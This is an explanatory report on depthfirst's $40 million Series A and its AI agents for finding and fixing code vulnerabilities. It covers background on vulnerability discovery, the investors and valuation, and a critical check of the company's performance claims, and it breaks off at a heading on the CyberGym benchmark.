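# depthfirst's $40 million Series A and its AI agents for code security

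## What are software vulnerabilities, and how were they found before AI agents?

On 14 January 2026 depthfirst, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, announced a $40 million Series A, the first large round in which a young company sells shares to venture investors. It sells AI agents that look for security flaws in a customer's code and propose fixes. To explain its investment, Accel (2026), the venture firm that led the round, argued the same day that programmers with AI tools ship software faster and that attackers use the same tools to search that software for weaknesses.

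A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner forbids. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, can't be used this way. For example, an online shop might show customers their invoices on a web page with the invoice number in its address. A customer who changes the number sees someone else's invoice, because the program checks that the invoice exists but not whose it is. The program doesn't crash, and its code runs as written.

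Specialists call this an insecure direct object reference. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, links this type of flaw to the exposure of more than 800 million personal financial files at one US organisation in 2019. The agencies add that no simple library can prevent it, since each program has its own rules about who may see what. Memory errors are a very different type of vulnerability. They occur mostly in languages such as C and C++, where a program can read or write outside the space it set aside for a piece of data. An attacker may be able to use such an error to cause a crash, leak data or take control of the machine.

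### From discovery to patch

Someone who finds a flaw in another party's software normally reports it privately to the supplier, which may be a company or a few volunteers. The two sides often agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the flaw while the supplier writes a fix, called a patch. These steps are a custom, not a legal requirement. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list them as common practice and do not require a particular disclosure policy.

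A CVE is a public catalogue number for one disclosed vulnerability, which lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE programme's rules, the organisation closest to the product, often the supplier itself, has the first opportunity to assign the number. A supplier without that authority can ask MITRE, which acts as the programme's secretariat, and MITRE will take a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. The programme tells its numbering authorities not to number flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in a company's in-house software is normally not in the catalogue, however serious it was. Much of what a security firm finds for its customers will be of that kind.

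Published flaws also usually carry a severity score, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), puts "high" at 7.0 to 8.9 and "critical" at 9.0 and above. These scores don't measure risk to a particular firm, for which a critical flaw on one disconnected machine may matter less than a medium one on its public website. NVD analysts also assume the worst where a supplier withholds details, so a flaw can score 10.0 for lack of information. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitting organisation gives one, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). As a result, a new CVE may now carry only the supplier's own score.

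### Static analysis, fuzzing and human review

Static analysis means checking source code against fixed rules without running it. One rule might look for a function known to be dangerous, and another might trace whether text typed by a visitor reaches a database command unchecked. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 such tools and found that most of them target a small set of well-known weaknesses, chiefly memory errors and injection flaws, in which a program treats a visitor's text as a command. The invoice flaw falls outside that set because no general-purpose rule encodes who owns an invoice in a particular shop.

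The tools also raise many false alarms. To avoid missing a flaw, an analyser checks routes through the program that no real run could take, and it reports problems on those routes too. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 433 alarms for three common kinds of bug from an analyser at the Chinese company Tencent. They found that 328 were false.

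Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran a harsher test in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They ran several releases of three well-known analysers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the repair in place, and counted the alerts in the files involved in the repair. The alert counts barely distinguished vulnerable snapshots from repaired ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, every configuration scored between 0.495 and 0.526. In one case, the web-traffic program HAProxy, CodeQL gave the same warning before and after the repair because the warning was about a line the repair didn't change.

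Unlike static analysis, fuzzing runs the program. Engineers feed it many generated inputs to see which make it fail, usually after building in detectors that write a crash report as soon as the program mishandles memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for important open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 of those projects. A fuzzer's report has an advantage over a static analyser's because it includes a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates that the vulnerability is real. But a fuzzer may never reach some parts of the code, as Hermann and colleagues point out, and it may miss a flaw that needs a very particular input. It also needs a failure that it can recognise. A crash detector would miss the flaw in the invoice page because the page returns a complete invoice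 without crashing.

A person who looked at the code would see the problem at once. Programmers read each other's changes before merging them into the main code, and companies hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. Reviewers and testers understand what the software is for, but their work is slow and expensive, and the results depend heavily on individual skill. They also have a lot of code to search. The median project in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues has 387,491 lines, and the median patch changed seven. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 flaws that had entered some of the world's most closely watched programs, such as Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL, before anyone reported them.

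### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. Given the shop's code, an agent can open the file behind the invoice page, follow it into the file that handles log-ins, and compare it with the pages for orders and addresses. If those pages check who owns a record and the invoice page does not, the agent can guess the unwritten rule that customers should see only their own invoices. It can then test that guess on a private copy of the shop with two invented customers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, agents work on memory errors in much the same way. The agent reads the code, writes a test input, runs the program on it, checks for a crash report, and revises the input. During that work, agents running on models from early 2025 found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of the projects.

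*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a static analyser with several AI agents on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Three of the flaws were of the invoice type, concerning who may read or change what. The static analyser found none of them, and the agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code found two or three. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. All five authors work for Snyk, which sells the static analyser, though this result is unfavourable to it.

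Agents also miss many flaws. Yang and colleagues gave eight recent models the 265 changes that had introduced flaws, without any hint of what was wrong, and individual models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. They found about half of the logic errors and nearly three in four of the memory errors. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. The agents therefore failed more often at identifying the flaw than at finding where to look, which is a reason to want agents that test what they suspect.

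An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model, so a buyer can't judge how well a product works from its model alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a test of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. The harness also matters in security work. The standard review instructions in Claude Code exclude or restrict three kinds of flaw, and when Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions, the same model found 16 of the 20 flaws of those kinds instead of 9. Yang and colleagues tried two harnesses made specially for security. One raised the share of flaws found by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the typical cost, and the other lowered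 it by 8.3 points.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers measure how well a tool finds flaws. Suppose a program has 20 real vulnerabilities and a tool files 100 reports, 10 of which describe real ones.

- Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that the tool finds: 10 of 20, or 50%.
- Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are real vulnerabilities: 10 of 100, or 10%.

The other 90 reports are false positives, meaning they flag vulnerabilities that don't exist, but someone still has to check them. Developers at Tencent told Du and colleagues that checking a report takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that pace, the 90 false positives would take 15 to 30 hours of skilled work, and ten vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered.

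A tool can easily score well on either measure alone. Flagging every line of the program would give a recall of 100% but be useless, and filing a single correct report would give a precision of 100% but miss 19 of the 20 flaws. If a rival product filed 12 reports on the same program and 6 were real, its recall would be 30% and its precision 50%. It would find four fewer flaws but give the team 6 false alarms instead of 90. A bank might still prefer the tool that finds more flaws. A company with two engineers probably would not, because they would stop reading the reports after a few weeks of false alarms.

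The share of flaws a tool finds can differ widely from its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. In tests reported in *QLCoder* (2025), which proposes its own method, CodeQL found 20.0% of 130 known CVEs with an average precision of about 5.5%. In the comparison by Tal and colleagues, Snyk's static analyser found 89 of 108 flaws and Claude Code with the model Opus 5 found 85, which is no real difference on a sample of that size. But the analyser filed 425 reports and the agent 114, giving the agent a precision of 74.6% against the analyser's 20.9%. The gap is partly an artefact, because most of the analyser's extra reports concerned kinds of problem that the test did not score, and some may be real. On the scored kinds alone, precision was 81% for the agent and 69% for the analyser. Together the two tools found 101 of the 108 flaws, so a customer could sensibly run both. The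 static analyser took eight minutes to scan all 20 applications, while the comparable AI agents took hours.

Recall is also hard to measure on a customer's own code, and no vendor can change that, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in it. The customer can count the real flaws among a tool's reports but not the ones it missed. The example above assumes the figure of 20, and researchers who build a benchmark start from flaws they already know about.

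### The argument for new tools

In its announcement, depthfirst says the older methods no longer suffice because AI coding tools are producing vulnerabilities faster and AI is helping attackers. It gives no figures for either claim.

Researchers have begun to measure the security of AI-written code, and the results are less dramatic than the claim. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) compares contributions by coding agents with human ones. Per line, the agents' code drew 1.14 times as many security alerts from Semgrep as human code, and 1.51 times as many high-severity alerts. However, Tang and colleagues found that alerts hardly distinguish flawed code from repaired code. The agents' code needed later security fixes at 1.20 times the human rate, but the margin of error (0.82 to 1.75) is wide enough that there may be no difference. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) looks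 at code from five coding agents and finds no class of vulnerability more common in their combined code than in human code. Passwords left in the code were rarer overall, although one of the five agents, Claude Code, left them more often than people did.

Volume is the better argument. If AI-written code is as flawed as human code and there is much more of it, the number of flaws rises while the hours available for reading code do not. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that human review of agent-written code is a dead end because waiting for reviewers comes to limit how fast a company can work. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, though the paper does not measure the effect.

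The evidence on attackers is indirect. An agent that finds flaws for a program's owner can also find them for anyone else who has the code, and open-source code is available to everyone. Agents are also improving quickly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. These tests measured the models' ability to find flaws, not the number of attacks. An agent with a recall of 50% misses half the flaws, which would disappoint a defender, but it is more than good enough for an intruder, who needs only one flaw and has no reason to report it. In an earlier study that Tang and colleagues cite, attacks on flaws unknown to the supplier went undisclosed for 312 days on average.

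## Who put up the $40 million, and on what terms?

In a Series A, a company creates new shares and sells them to several investors at once. One venture firm, the lead investor, negotiates the price and other terms, usually puts in the most money, and often takes a board seat. Other firms, called participants, buy smaller amounts on much the same terms, as do angels, who are individuals investing their own money. The share price implies a value for the whole company. If the two sides agree that a company is worth $40 million and investors add $10 million, the company is then worth $50 million, including the new cash, and those investors own a fifth of it. Venture investors call the $40 million the pre-money valuation and the $50 million the post-money valuation.

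### The January round

Accel led depthfirst's round through Sara Ittelson, a partner who works with young companies. The venture firms Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC and SV Angel also took part. Fenwick, the law firm that represented depthfirst in the deal, gives the same list. NFX Signal's *Sara Ittelson*, an entry in a directory of investors, lists Jack Altman and Alex Pall as her co-investors in depthfirst. Altman founded Alt Capital, and his brother Sam runs OpenAI. Pall, of Mantis VC, is half of the pop duo the Chainsmokers.

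depthfirst did not publish the valuation, the share of the company it sold or the amount each investor paid. Ittelson's seat on depthfirst's board became public later, in *Sara Ittelson*, her profile on Accel's website. The seat gives her a say in how the company spends the money and whether it sells itself.

depthfirst said in January that it would spend the money on research and development, sales and marketing, and hiring in applied research, engineering, product and sales. Those categories cover nearly everything a young software company pays for, and depthfirst didn't say how it would divide the money among them.

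### The five angels

depthfirst named five individual investors but did not say where they worked. In January 2026 their positions were as follows.

- Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist. He left in August 2026 to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).
- Kirsten Green ran Forerunner Ventures, the venture firm she founded, which is best known for backing consumer companies.
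- Colin Evans worked at OpenAI on partnerships with startups and venture firms, according to NFX Signal's *Colin Evans*.
- Logan Kilpatrick worked at Google on the products through which outside developers use its Gemini models.
- Julian Schrittwieser was a researcher at Anthropic. Earlier, at Google DeepMind, he was the lead author of the work on MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go without being given the rules.

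Four of the five worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models can also look for flaws in code. depthfirst described them as angel investors, so their investments do not mean that their employers backed the company. depthfirst has not published the size of any individual's stake.

Dean is the best known of the five, and much of the coverage named him. His investment carries some information because he understands what current models can do and could ask the founders technical questions that few venture investors would think of. He may also have known the work of co-founder Andrea Michi, who worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind while Dean was one of the project's technical leads.

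But by July 2025 Dean had backed 37 AI startups in two years, about one every three weeks, according to Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave*. Most were very young. Angels at that stage expect many of their companies to fail and hope that one or two will pay for the rest, so Dean's investment doesn't mean he expects depthfirst to succeed.

In March 2026, two months after the depthfirst announcement, Dean appeared among the angels in a $40 million round for RunSybil, another company whose AI agents look for security flaws. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) reports that RunSybil's agents attack running software, as a penetration tester would. The two products therefore differ in method, though customers could still see them as alternatives. Dean's investments suggest that he expects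 agents to matter in security and thought depthfirst a plausible bet. They are not evidence for the performance figures that depthfirst published with its Series A. Those figures came from the company, which quoted none of the angels in support of them.

### The founders

Qasim Mithani, the chief executive, was head of infrastructure at Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing large amounts of data. Before that, he held senior engineering posts at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Daniele Perito, the executive chair, co-founded Faire, an online wholesale marketplace where independent shops buy stock. He was also on the founding team of Cash App, a payments app, and did postdoctoral research in security at the University of California, Berkeley. Michi, the chief technology officer, led research engineers at Google DeepMind and worked on training Gemini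 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well.

Accel's account gives the founders less of a security background than Simplify's *DepthFirst*, a profile on a jobs site. The profile summarises a March 2026 Forbes article that describes Mithani as the former head of security at Databricks and Perito as the former cybersecurity chief of Block, which owns Cash App. The two accounts may describe different periods of the same careers. A customer choosing a security supplier would want to know which is right, particularly for Mithani, because running a company's infrastructure is a different job from defending it.

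The early staff came mostly from general software engineering. In September 2025, depthfirst's team page listed six founding employees besides the three founders. Three had worked at Databricks, and only one, Mav Levin, had a job title in security. He had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit.

### Ties between founders and investors

Ittelson, the Accel partner who led the round, used to work at Faire, which depthfirst's executive chair, Perito, co-founded. She was Faire's head of strategic partnerships for several years, according to Shoptalk's *Sara Ittelson*, a speaker's biography for a retail conference, and left for Accel in January 2022, according to the firm's *Welcome, Sara Ittelson!* (2022). When Accel announced the investment, it listed Faire among Perito's achievements but did not mention that Ittelson had worked there, although this was in her public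 biographies.

Other links run through the same few institutions:

- Forerunner, Green's firm, was an early investor in Faire. Green put her own money into depthfirst in January, and Forerunner followed in March.
- The House Fund, which also joined in March, specialises in companies with connections to Berkeley, where Perito did his research.
- Michi and Schrittwieser were both among the many co-authors of a 2023 paper in *Nature* on AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to sort data.

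Ties like these are ordinary in venture capital and aren't evidence of anything improper. A company with four months of sales has little history to examine, so investors rely on what they know about the founders. Ittelson probably knew more about how Perito builds a company than a stranger could have learned in a few weeks of meetings. Their relationship also makes Accel's decision weaker evidence about the product. An investor may back a trusted founder before anyone can tell whether the technology is better than its rivals', and expect the founder to change the product if it isn't.

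### A "$400B corner"

In the January announcement, Ittelson called software security a "$400B corner of the enterprise market". depthfirst and Accel gave no source for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with independent estimates. Gartner, a research firm that tracks technology spending, forecast in July 2025 that organisations and consumers worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. Ittelson's figure is about two thirds larger, even though Gartner's total covers the whole field, including firewalls, antivirus programs, systems that control who can log in, and consultants' fees.

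depthfirst sells into a much smaller part of that market. Gartner's nearest category is application security, which consists largely of tools for finding flaws in software that a company writes or runs. In 2023 the firm forecast that customers would spend less than $7 billion on it in 2024, about a sixtieth of Ittelson's number. The category has grown since, and AI agents might take over work that companies now pay penetration testers and their own engineers to do, which Gartner counts elsewhere or not at all. Even a generous allowance for that leaves a large gap.

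Accel did not need a $400 billion market to justify its investment. One per cent of a $7 billion market is $70 million a year, and a young software company with sales of that size would usually be worth several hundred million dollars. The $400 billion figure is exaggerated, though, and does not measure what companies spend on products like depthfirst's.

### The $80 million that followed

On 31 March 2026, 76 days after the first announcement, depthfirst (2026) announced an $80 million Series B, which brought its total funding to $120 million. Meritech Capital led the round, and Arsham Memarzadeh, a general partner, spoke for the firm. Forerunner and The House Fund were new to the list of venture firms. Accel, Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures and Mantis VC invested again. The company named every firm from the January announcement except SV Angel, but it did not say that its list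 of returning investors was complete.

In January depthfirst said it wanted money for research, sales and hiring of most kinds. In March it said it planned to train more security models of its own, enlarge its AI research team and win more large customers, and it introduced its first security model, dfs-mini1, the same day. Training models is expensive, which may be part of the reason the company went back to investors so soon. It was also a good time for a founder to sell shares if, as Mithani said, stock market investors were beginning to recognise that AI would disrupt established security products.

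The March valuation is more informative than one set by existing shareholders would have been, because a new investor, Meritech, led the round. Accel and the other January investors gained on paper from a high valuation. Meritech had no existing shares to mark up, so it had reason to bargain for a lower price. It also has no obvious public tie to the founders like Ittelson's.

depthfirst did not publish that price. The trade press reports, including Arghire, in *Depthfirst Raises $80 Million in Series B Funding*, follow the company's announcement and give no valuation either. The public figure comes from Forbes, which put the valuation at $580 million in March and repeated it in Forbes' *This Startup's AI Found Critical Vulnerabilities That Anthropic's Mythos Missed* (2026), published in May. Forbes does not specify whether the $580 million includes the new $80 million, and the answer changes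 the share of the company that the investors bought.

| | If $580 million includes the new money | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $500 million | $580 million |
| Value after the round | $580 million | $660 million |
| Share sold for $80 million | 13.8% | 12.1% |

The first reading seems more likely, because $500 million is the kind of round number two sides settle on, but that is a guess. The difference is small. Existing shareholders, including the founders, the staff and the January investors, together kept between 86% and 88% of the company.

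How that remainder divides is unknown because it depends on the undisclosed price of the Series A. If the January investors bought 20% of the company, their $40 million would imply a post-money valuation of $200 million, and the company's value would have risen at least two and a half times in eleven weeks. If they bought 10%, the implied valuation would be $400 million and the rise much smaller. A 20% share is fairly typical for a Series A, but this round was larger than most, so that figure may not apply here.

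The $580 million valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the number of all shares. It does not mean that someone would pay that much for depthfirst, because the newest shares usually carry better rights than the others. Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, which entitles them to take back what they invested before founders and employees receive anything from a sale. depthfirst has not disclosed whether its investors have this right. If they have it in its usual form and the company sold for $120 million, the investors would receive all of the money and the founders would get nothing.

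### Revenue, losses and later funding

Private companies in the United States do not have to publish accounts, and depthfirst has disclosed neither its revenue nor its losses. According to Simplify's summary of the March Forbes article, depthfirst had more than 20 customers and claimed that its revenue had grown 300%, or quadrupled, over two quarters. Revenue probably started low, because the product had been on general sale only since late 2025. A rise from $250,000 to $1 million a quarter would fit the claim as well as a rise from $2.5 million to $10 million.

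As a made-up example, if 20 customers each paid depthfirst $250,000 a year, its annual revenue would be $5 million, and the $580 million valuation would be 116 times that. Meritech would have been paying mostly for expected growth, and very little for present sales. Larger contracts would lower the multiple, but customers' contracts are private too.

Business directories also disagree on the total raised. Simplify lists $140.8 million over three rounds, $20.8 million more than the company's own figure of $120 million, but it does not identify a third round and gives the total as $120 million elsewhere on the same page. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did DepthFirst Raise?* records two rounds and $120 million. The company's figure is the better one to use, but it does not explain how depthfirst paid its staff between its founding in 2024 and the Series A. In January the company said it had raised $40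 million in total, so either that sum included some earlier money or the founders covered the first costs themselves.

depthfirst was still giving its total as $120 million in June 2026, when it launched a product that blocks malicious open-source packages, and it does not appear to have announced another round by early December. Its costs have probably risen a good deal in the meantime. The team page of September 2025 showed nine people, and Simplify now puts the staff at somewhere between 51 and 200, with 19 jobs open.

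## What does the product do, and are the claims made for it supported?

depthfirst sells its agents under the name General Security Intelligence. Between suspecting a flaw and proposing a fix, they try to check that the flaw is real.

### From a repository to a fix

A customer starts by connecting a repository, which holds a program's code and its change history, from a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. This took Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for office workers, about ten minutes, according to depthfirst. Several language models then read the code in parallel, taking hours per repository. They build what depthfirst calls a component graph, a map of how data moves through the program, which services exchange it and which outside code those services depend on.

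Suppose the repository contains the code for the online shop whose invoice page never checks who owns an invoice. depthfirst says its agents catch this type of flaw by reasoning about what the code is supposed to do.

The agent then decides which suspected flaws deserve a person's time. It works out what an attacker would need, such as an ordinary customer account and a guessable invoice number, and checks whether those conditions hold. If they do, depthfirst tries the attack on the customer's running application and reports only the flaws it can trigger to the customer's engineers. This filter should raise precision, but it may lower recall by suppressing real flaws that the test fails to trigger. Moveworks received a report of suppressed alerts with a reason for each, so its engineers could look for such mistakes if they had time.

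For a confirmed flaw, depthfirst writes a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer can accept, alter or reject. In the shop, the change might be a line of code that lets only an invoice's owner view it. If the developer merges the change, depthfirst repeats the attack and marks the flaw as resolved only if the attack now fails. Developers can also comment on bad suggestions, and the system uses those comments to adjust later scans.

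The agents also check each pull request from the customer's programmers, which takes two to five minutes. A full scan takes hours, so the quick check presumably relies on the map from an earlier full scan.

### Coverage and additions in 2026

In March 2026, depthfirst advertised five kinds of coverage:

- The customer's own code, both in full scans and in pull requests.
- Outside components, chiefly open-source packages. The system looks for known vulnerabilities that the customer's program can actually reach.
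- Secrets, such as passwords and access keys left in the code.
- Infrastructure, in particular containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.
- Running applications, which the agents attack as a penetration tester would.

Tests on running applications have since become more central. In March the company listed them separately and said it checked the conditions for an attack before reporting a flaw. It now says a flaw must also pass a live test. The performance figures from January and March may therefore describe a product that worked differently from today's.

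Customers can also correct the system's threat model, which is its description of what a program must protect and from whom. For each repository, they write in plain language what the service does, who uses it and what data it handles, and the system adjusts its findings accordingly. The shop's owner could explain that invoices are private but product reviews are public. Customers can also write their own detection rules in plain English. The March sales page mentioned neither feature, so both are probably newer.

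The largest addition was the Dependency Firewall of June 2026, which screens for malicious packages. Unlike vulnerable packages, these are written to do harm, often under a name that resembles a popular package's. The harm can begin during installation, before anyone has reviewed the code. According to depthfirst's *Introducing Dependency Firewall*, the system analyses each open-source package when its author publishes it, by reading the code, running the package to observe its behaviour and checking for anything odd about the publisher. When a developer or an AI agent later requests the package, the firewall allows it, blocks it or holds it for review.

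Customers can also refuse any package younger than a set age. This could stop new malware that the analysis misses, because other people would have time to discover it.

In its press release for the firewall, depthfirst promised that "nothing dangerous makes it through". It published no detection rate, and the same release explains how customers can override a wrong verdict. A system that sometimes blocks safe packages can presumably also let a dangerous one pass. The release cites Verizon's finding that 48% of the data breaches it analysed involved ransomware, but that figure does not show how many began with a malicious package. The release's only testimonial comes from an unnamed security chief at a Fortune 100 company.

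### Eight times the true positives

In January, depthfirst said its agents find eight times as many real vulnerabilities as traditional static analysis tools, with 85% fewer false positives. It did not name the tools or the code, give the number of flaws, or say who decided which reports were real. These ratios are not tied to any test an outsider could repeat, unlike the 90% improvement depthfirst announced on the public CyberGym benchmark.

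Products of very different quality could meet both claims. The table shows two invented examples, each on a program with 100 real vulnerabilities.

| | Static analyser finds | New product finds | New product's precision | New product's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong product | 10 real, 100 false | 80 real, 15 false | 84% | 80% |
| Weak product | 1 real, 1,000 false | 8 real, 150 false | 5% | 8% |

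Most security teams would be delighted with the strong product and would soon give up on the weak one.

In the table, the 85% is a cut in the number of false positives. It could also mean a cut in the share of reports that are false. The weak product would then report one or two false positives, instead of 150, along with its 8 real flaws.

If depthfirst found eight times as many flaws as the static analysers, the analysers found at most 12.5% of the flaws in that comparison, since no tool can find more than 100%. Static analysers have done better in published tests. CodeQL found 20% of the known CVEs in the *QLCoder* tests, and Snyk's analyser found 89 of 108 flaws (82%) in the comparison by Tal and colleagues.

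depthfirst must therefore have used code on which static analysers do badly. It may have contained many flaws like the one in the invoice page, which fixed rules rarely catch. Or it may have been customers' code that an older scanner had checked for years. Engineers would already have fixed much of what that scanner could find, leaving mainly the flaws it misses, and almost any new tool would then look good beside it.

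The company's account of Moveworks doesn't fit the ratios either. In a two-week trial there, the system raised about a tenth as many findings as the security team was used to. With 85% fewer false positives and more real flaws found, the total would have stayed above 15% of its old level. If the product found at least as many real flaws as the old scanner, false positives must have fallen by more than 90%. That would be better than the advertised figure, but it suggests results vary between customers, and depthfirst doesn't say whose results the January ratios describe.

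### Two figures for AngelList

The most detailed public account of a trial is about AngelList, which connects startup founders with investors. AngelList ran the product on one repository for two weeks, and the agents reported 15 vulnerabilities with no false positives, according to depthfirst. AngelList's engineers already knew about some of the vulnerabilities but not others, even though the company had used a static analyser, Claude Code, penetration tests and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

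This is a good result, especially because AngelList was already using another AI agent, but the sample is small. A tool whose reports are wrong 10% of the time would still have about a 20% chance of filing 15 correct ones in a row. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

AngelList was dissatisfied with its earlier AI scans because repeated runs on the same code gave different results. depthfirst says its own product behaved consistently from run to run, but doesn't say how often the runs agreed.

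The accounts of what AngelList gained disagree. In the January press release, AngelList's head of security, Alberto Martinez, says the product "doubled the efficiency" of his security engineers. Accel wrote the same day that he credited it with cutting their workload by 70%. Doubling efficiency would halve the effort needed for the same work, but a 70% cut would require each hour to achieve about 3.3 times as much as before.

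In March, depthfirst's sales page and customer page both carried nearly the same quotation, but with "roughly 70%" in place of the doubled efficiency, so Accel did not simply misquote him. In its case study, the company claims that efficiency *more* than doubled, which is compatible with either number.

The case study gives no measurements, such as hours spent before and after, to support either figure. It names only two members of AngelList's security team, so both figures are probably a manager's impression. His account of what changed is more useful. The team no longer has to write a new scanner rule for each type of flaw it finds and then deal with the false alarms the rule causes.

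### The merge rate

In March, depthfirst said that developers accept and merge 80% of its proposed fixes. This claim deserves more weight than the January ratios because the customers' developers decide which fixes to merge, and they have to maintain the code. But depthfirst did not say how many customers or fixes the figure covers.

depthfirst's figures for individual customers are a little lower. Moveworks accepted more than 130 recommendations in a few weeks, and depthfirst's case study gives the acceptance rate as 76% in one place and 74% in another. depthfirst says that Persona, which verifies people's identities online, acted on "more than 70%". These rates may not measure the same thing, since a developer can act on a warning without merging the proposed fix. Some recommendations may not concern security. One Moveworks developer praised the product for flagging code quality problems,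 and a suggestion to tidy up a function is easier to accept than a change to the log-in system.

A merged fix can also be wrong. Wheeler's guide for developers and security researchers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, describes PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests repairs to C and C++ programs. About half the time, AI systems fully repaired the flaw without breaking anything else. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and every agent failed on the same 67.

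Other evidence in the guide is more disputed. The password company 1Password found that AI fixes for complex flaws succeeded only 26% of the time. The security firm Trail of Bits later criticised the instructions given to the agents and found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. Wheeler warns that the 86% figure is too generous, because a patch can block one attack without fully repairing the flaw.

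The same warning applies to depthfirst's practice of repeating an attack after a merge. In the shop, a poor fix might protect the invoice page but leave the same data exposed through the page that prints receipts. The repeated attack on the invoice page would fail, and the system would mark the flaw as resolved. Repeating the attack is still useful because it would catch a fix that does nothing. None of the studies in the guide tested depthfirst's product, and its fixes may be better or worse than those of general-purpose agents.

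### "Many orders of magnitude higher recall"

The March announcement also claims "many orders of magnitude higher recall" than other approaches. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "many" could hardly mean fewer than three. If depthfirst found every flaw, a rival with recall three orders of magnitude lower would find one in a thousand.

Rival tools find a fair share of flaws. Even the weakest AI model that Yang and colleagues tested found about a third of the flaws, so a tool that found every one would find only about three times as many.

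The claim also conflicts with depthfirst's own figure from January. On the same code, a tool that finds eight times as many real vulnerabilities has eight times the recall, which is less than one order of magnitude. The tool would have had to improve greatly in eleven weeks, and the company published no test showing that it did. The March claim is best read as an exaggeration.

### Customers and outside evidence

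depthfirst's January announcement named four customers: AngelList, Moveworks, Lovable, whose product builds software from written descriptions, and Supabase, which runs databases for developers. Accel added Persona and said the company had signed at least one new business customer a week since launch. In March, depthfirst also named ClickUp, which makes project-management software, and incident.io, whose software helps companies respond to outages. It mentioned Fortune 500 companies too, without identifying them.

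The security chiefs of AngelList, Moveworks and Persona have given detailed statements under their own names, which is good evidence that real companies use depthfirst's product and like it. Some of the details are informative. For example, Moveworks says the product helped it confirm quickly that it was not affected by the Shai-Hulud 2.0 campaign of November 2025, in which attackers compromised hundreds of open-source packages. Other details are too vague to assess. Persona's director of security says his "code-security coverage" doubled, which could mean that the product checks more code or that it looks for more kinds of flaw.

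depthfirst chose which customers to quote, and a company that tried the product and rejected it would not appear on its website. Even a satisfied customer can't report the flaws that the agents missed.

No independent test or critical user account of General Security Intelligence appears to be public. In mid-2026, PeerSpot's *depthfirst General Security Intelligence Reviews* had no reviews. G2's *Depthfirst Reviews* had no user reviews either, but it repeated the company's 85% figure as a product feature and listed the product under software testing rather than security. FeaturedCustomers gives depthfirst 4.9 out of 5 from 25 "reference ratings", but it shows only three customers, and the only testimonial it displays in full is the AngelList quotation.

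Outsiders can more easily check depthfirst's reports to open-source projects, because the software's maintainers judge them. But these reports can't establish the product's precision. A human security engineer verifies every flaw before the company reports it to a project, according to depthfirst's *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and outsiders don't see how many false positives that engineer rejects.

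Projects that use the product may give more candid accounts of it, because their maintainers often discuss tools in public. In May 2026 depthfirst offered critical open-source projects up to $5 million in credits, and its *Open Defense Initiative* lists FFmpeg, Envoy and Kata among those that have signed up.

A prospective customer could test the agents on its own code during the free two-week trial that depthfirst has offered. It could run them on a copy of the code from before its engineers fixed a few dozen known flaws, and count how many of those flaws the agents find. That would give a rough measure of recall on the customer's own software, which none of depthfirst's published figures provides.

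## What was the 90 percent improvement on the CyberGym benchmark?

Of the performance figures depthfirst published with its Series A, only the 90% improvement comes from a public test. In late 2025 the company built an agent system that solved about 53% of the CyberGym tasks it attempted. Anthropic had earlier published a score of about 28% for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is about 25 percentage points, a relative improvement of roughly 90%.

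### What CyberGym measures

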